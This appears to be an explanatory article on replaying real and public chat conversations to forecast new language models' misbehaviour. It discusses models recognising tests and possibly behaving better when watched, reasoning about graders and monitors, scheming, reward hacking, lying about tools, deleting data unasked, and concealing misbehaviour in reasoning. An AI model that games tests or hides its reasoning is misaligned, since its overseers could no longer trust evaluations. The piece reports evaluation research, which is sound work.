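A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. OpenAI reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* recalls first seeing this awareness arise spontaneously in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose output mentioned that it might be in a test in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases.

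Test questions are easy for models to recognise. Williams and colleagues found that models mostly relied on obvious signs, such as an exam-like style or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". A real user's request for help with a burning dinner has no such signs, because the user was not testing the model.

The researchers measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

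| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
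| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

About one in 19 real conversations looked like a test, often because the user was trying out the model or wanted help with school work. The replays looked like tests about as often. The mathematics exam shows that a model can recognise a test without reasoning about the graders. Awareness of being tested probably matters most in tests of honesty or obedience, where a model could get a better result by behaving differently than it normally would.

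Evaluation awareness resembles reactivity in people, but it is easier to avoid. Someone wearing a sound recorder knows it is there, and researchers can only wait for her to get used to it. A model can detect a test only from the text and its tools, so a realistic conversation removes most of the clues.

A model may act on a suspicion that it is being tested without mentioning it in its reasoning. Counting statements of awareness misses these cases, just as counting how often people mention the recorder misses people who change their behaviour without mentioning it.

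Researchers can look for such an effect in a chatbot's behaviour, unlike in people's, because the chatbot's real replies are already stored. If GPT-5.4 behaved better because it recognised the replay, its rates of bad behaviour would be lower in the replay than in the same real conversations. Every other fault in the replay environment also affects this gap, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of awareness directly. It only puts an upper limit on that effect, provided the other faults don't hide it.

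### Simulating the tools that an agent uses

A coding agent's next step depends on what its tools return, such as whether a test passes or fails. A replay must therefore reproduce the files and services that the original agent was using, which may have changed since. Running an unreleased model on live systems would also risk the damage that the replay is meant to predict.

OpenAI uses a second model to play the part of the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, for which they had the complete code. They gave the simulator four aids:

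- the original session, so that a repeated command can get the same answer
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of earlier commands and the responses to them
- access to online services that lets it read but not change anything

To measure realism, they showed another model two endings of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell the endings apart.

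A poor judge would also score about 50%, so the result depends on how good the judge is. OpenAI later used a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which correctly picked the real ending 58% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol's own sessions. But an older model had often written the real ending, so the judge may have noticed a difference between the two models' habits rather than a fault in the simulated tools.

Actual use also provides some evidence that replays can predict a new model's behaviour. The replays predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol.

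The replays predicted that the next model would be an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that graders flagged a seriously unwanted action in 34 of 54,218 replayed coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, down 53% from 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. Real requests were evidently less effective at preventing awareness here than in GPT-5.2's chats. Astra may have noticed flaws in the simulated tools, or it may wonder more often than other models whether it is being tested, even during real work. Measuring awareness in Astra's own real sessions would help distinguish between these explanations.

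If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the replays would exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI therefore looked separately at the tasks in which neither model had voiced suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so stated suspicion is unlikely to explain the improvement. Unstated suspicion still might, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning.

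### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so OpenAI also tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share their data in return for a free chatbot. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They then compared how often 19 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these replies and in real use.

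The predictions were off by a factor of roughly three on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old, about two-thirds of which contained no more than two user messages. The worst predictions were much less useful, and 5% were off by more than a factor of about 11. An auditor could use such a replay to learn that one problem is probably a hundred times as common as another, but would often get a twofold difference wrong.

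Williams and colleagues compared the two sources for three of the models. The average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

WildChat gave much worse predictions for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and falsely promising to work in the background. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme misses probably produced most of that figure, because the average error across all eight categories of deception and similar behaviour, including these six, was only 3.6. The weakness is unsurprising, since WildChat's short chats from 2023 and 2024 contain few requests that require a model to use tools for long. Even so, GPT-5.1's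 rate of calculator hacking on WildChat was similar to its rate in real use.

Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the graders saw only the model's replies and tool use, the average error for deception and similar behaviour rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. That is understandable, because a confident wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

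Public conversations also let anyone compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment with invented scenarios. The two methods ranked these 11 models almost identically (rank correlation 0.97).

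This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also appears in high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest a more mundane possibility, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults such as making things up. They also worried that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models, so they repeated the ranking with o3 as the grader. The order hardly changed, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a grader from another company would have been a better check.

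### What a replay leaves out

Replay shows how a different model would have replied to the same message, which usage records do not, but it does not show what the user would have done next. If the new model gives the mother of a coeliac child a recipe containing soy sauce, which often contains wheat, she might spot the mistake and object, or she might cook the dish.

A replay also fixes the earlier part of the conversation. Suppose the old model planned a user's dinners without asking about money, and she complained about the cost. A better model might have asked about her budget first, so she would never have written the complaint. The replay still tests the new model on how it answers that complaint, after a plan it would not have made.

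This may not matter much for similar models. GPT-5.4's conversations contain its own earlier replies, so the error of up to 2.5 from the change in conversations already includes some of this effect. Errors could be larger for a model that behaves very differently from its predecessor.

Replay may be particularly unreliable for problems that build up slowly. One of the 20 categories, emotional reliance, covers replies that encourage a harmful dependence on the chatbot. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 32.1. Keeping the earlier turns of each conversation fixed may have contributed to this gap, but so may faults in the replay software.

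Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. Simulated users would also be too cooperative, a problem other researchers have found. OpenAI uses simulated users in separate tests of conversations about mental health, where each user message responds to the model's last reply. It designs those users to be difficult, so the tests can't measure how often a problem occurs in ordinary use.

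The sample also excludes business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, temporary chats, conversations with a file attached, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A lawyer's conversation about an uploaded contract would therefore be missing. The forecasts apply to the remaining conversations, and only OpenAI could find out how much the excluded ones differ.

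OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Researchers could include a larger share of risky conversations and then correct for it. For example, if they included questions about poisons at 100 times the normal rate, they would count each failure on those questions as a hundredth of a failure. But they would have to know in advance which conversations are risky, so OpenAI still relies on adversarial testers and purpose-built tests for rare failures.

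A forecast can also match the measured outcome but be wrong about the behaviour, because the same graders are used for both. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 100 of every 100,000 replies as containing fabricated facts. If real fabrications triple from 10 to 30 per 100,000, the measured rate rises only from 110 to 130. Replay could predict both rates exactly, and OpenAI would conclude that little had changed. The company acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than the others.

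Finally, people may use a new model differently. If it can book restaurants, they will ask it to, but the old conversations were with a model that couldn't carry out that request. The four releases in the study were fairly similar products, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

OpenAI could test this by giving a new model to a random 1% of users a few weeks before everyone else. It could then compare their conversations with those of users still on the old model, and replay both sets to see how much the difference matters. The trial would expose some people to whatever the new model does wrong, and a few weeks may be too short for them to learn what they can ask of it.
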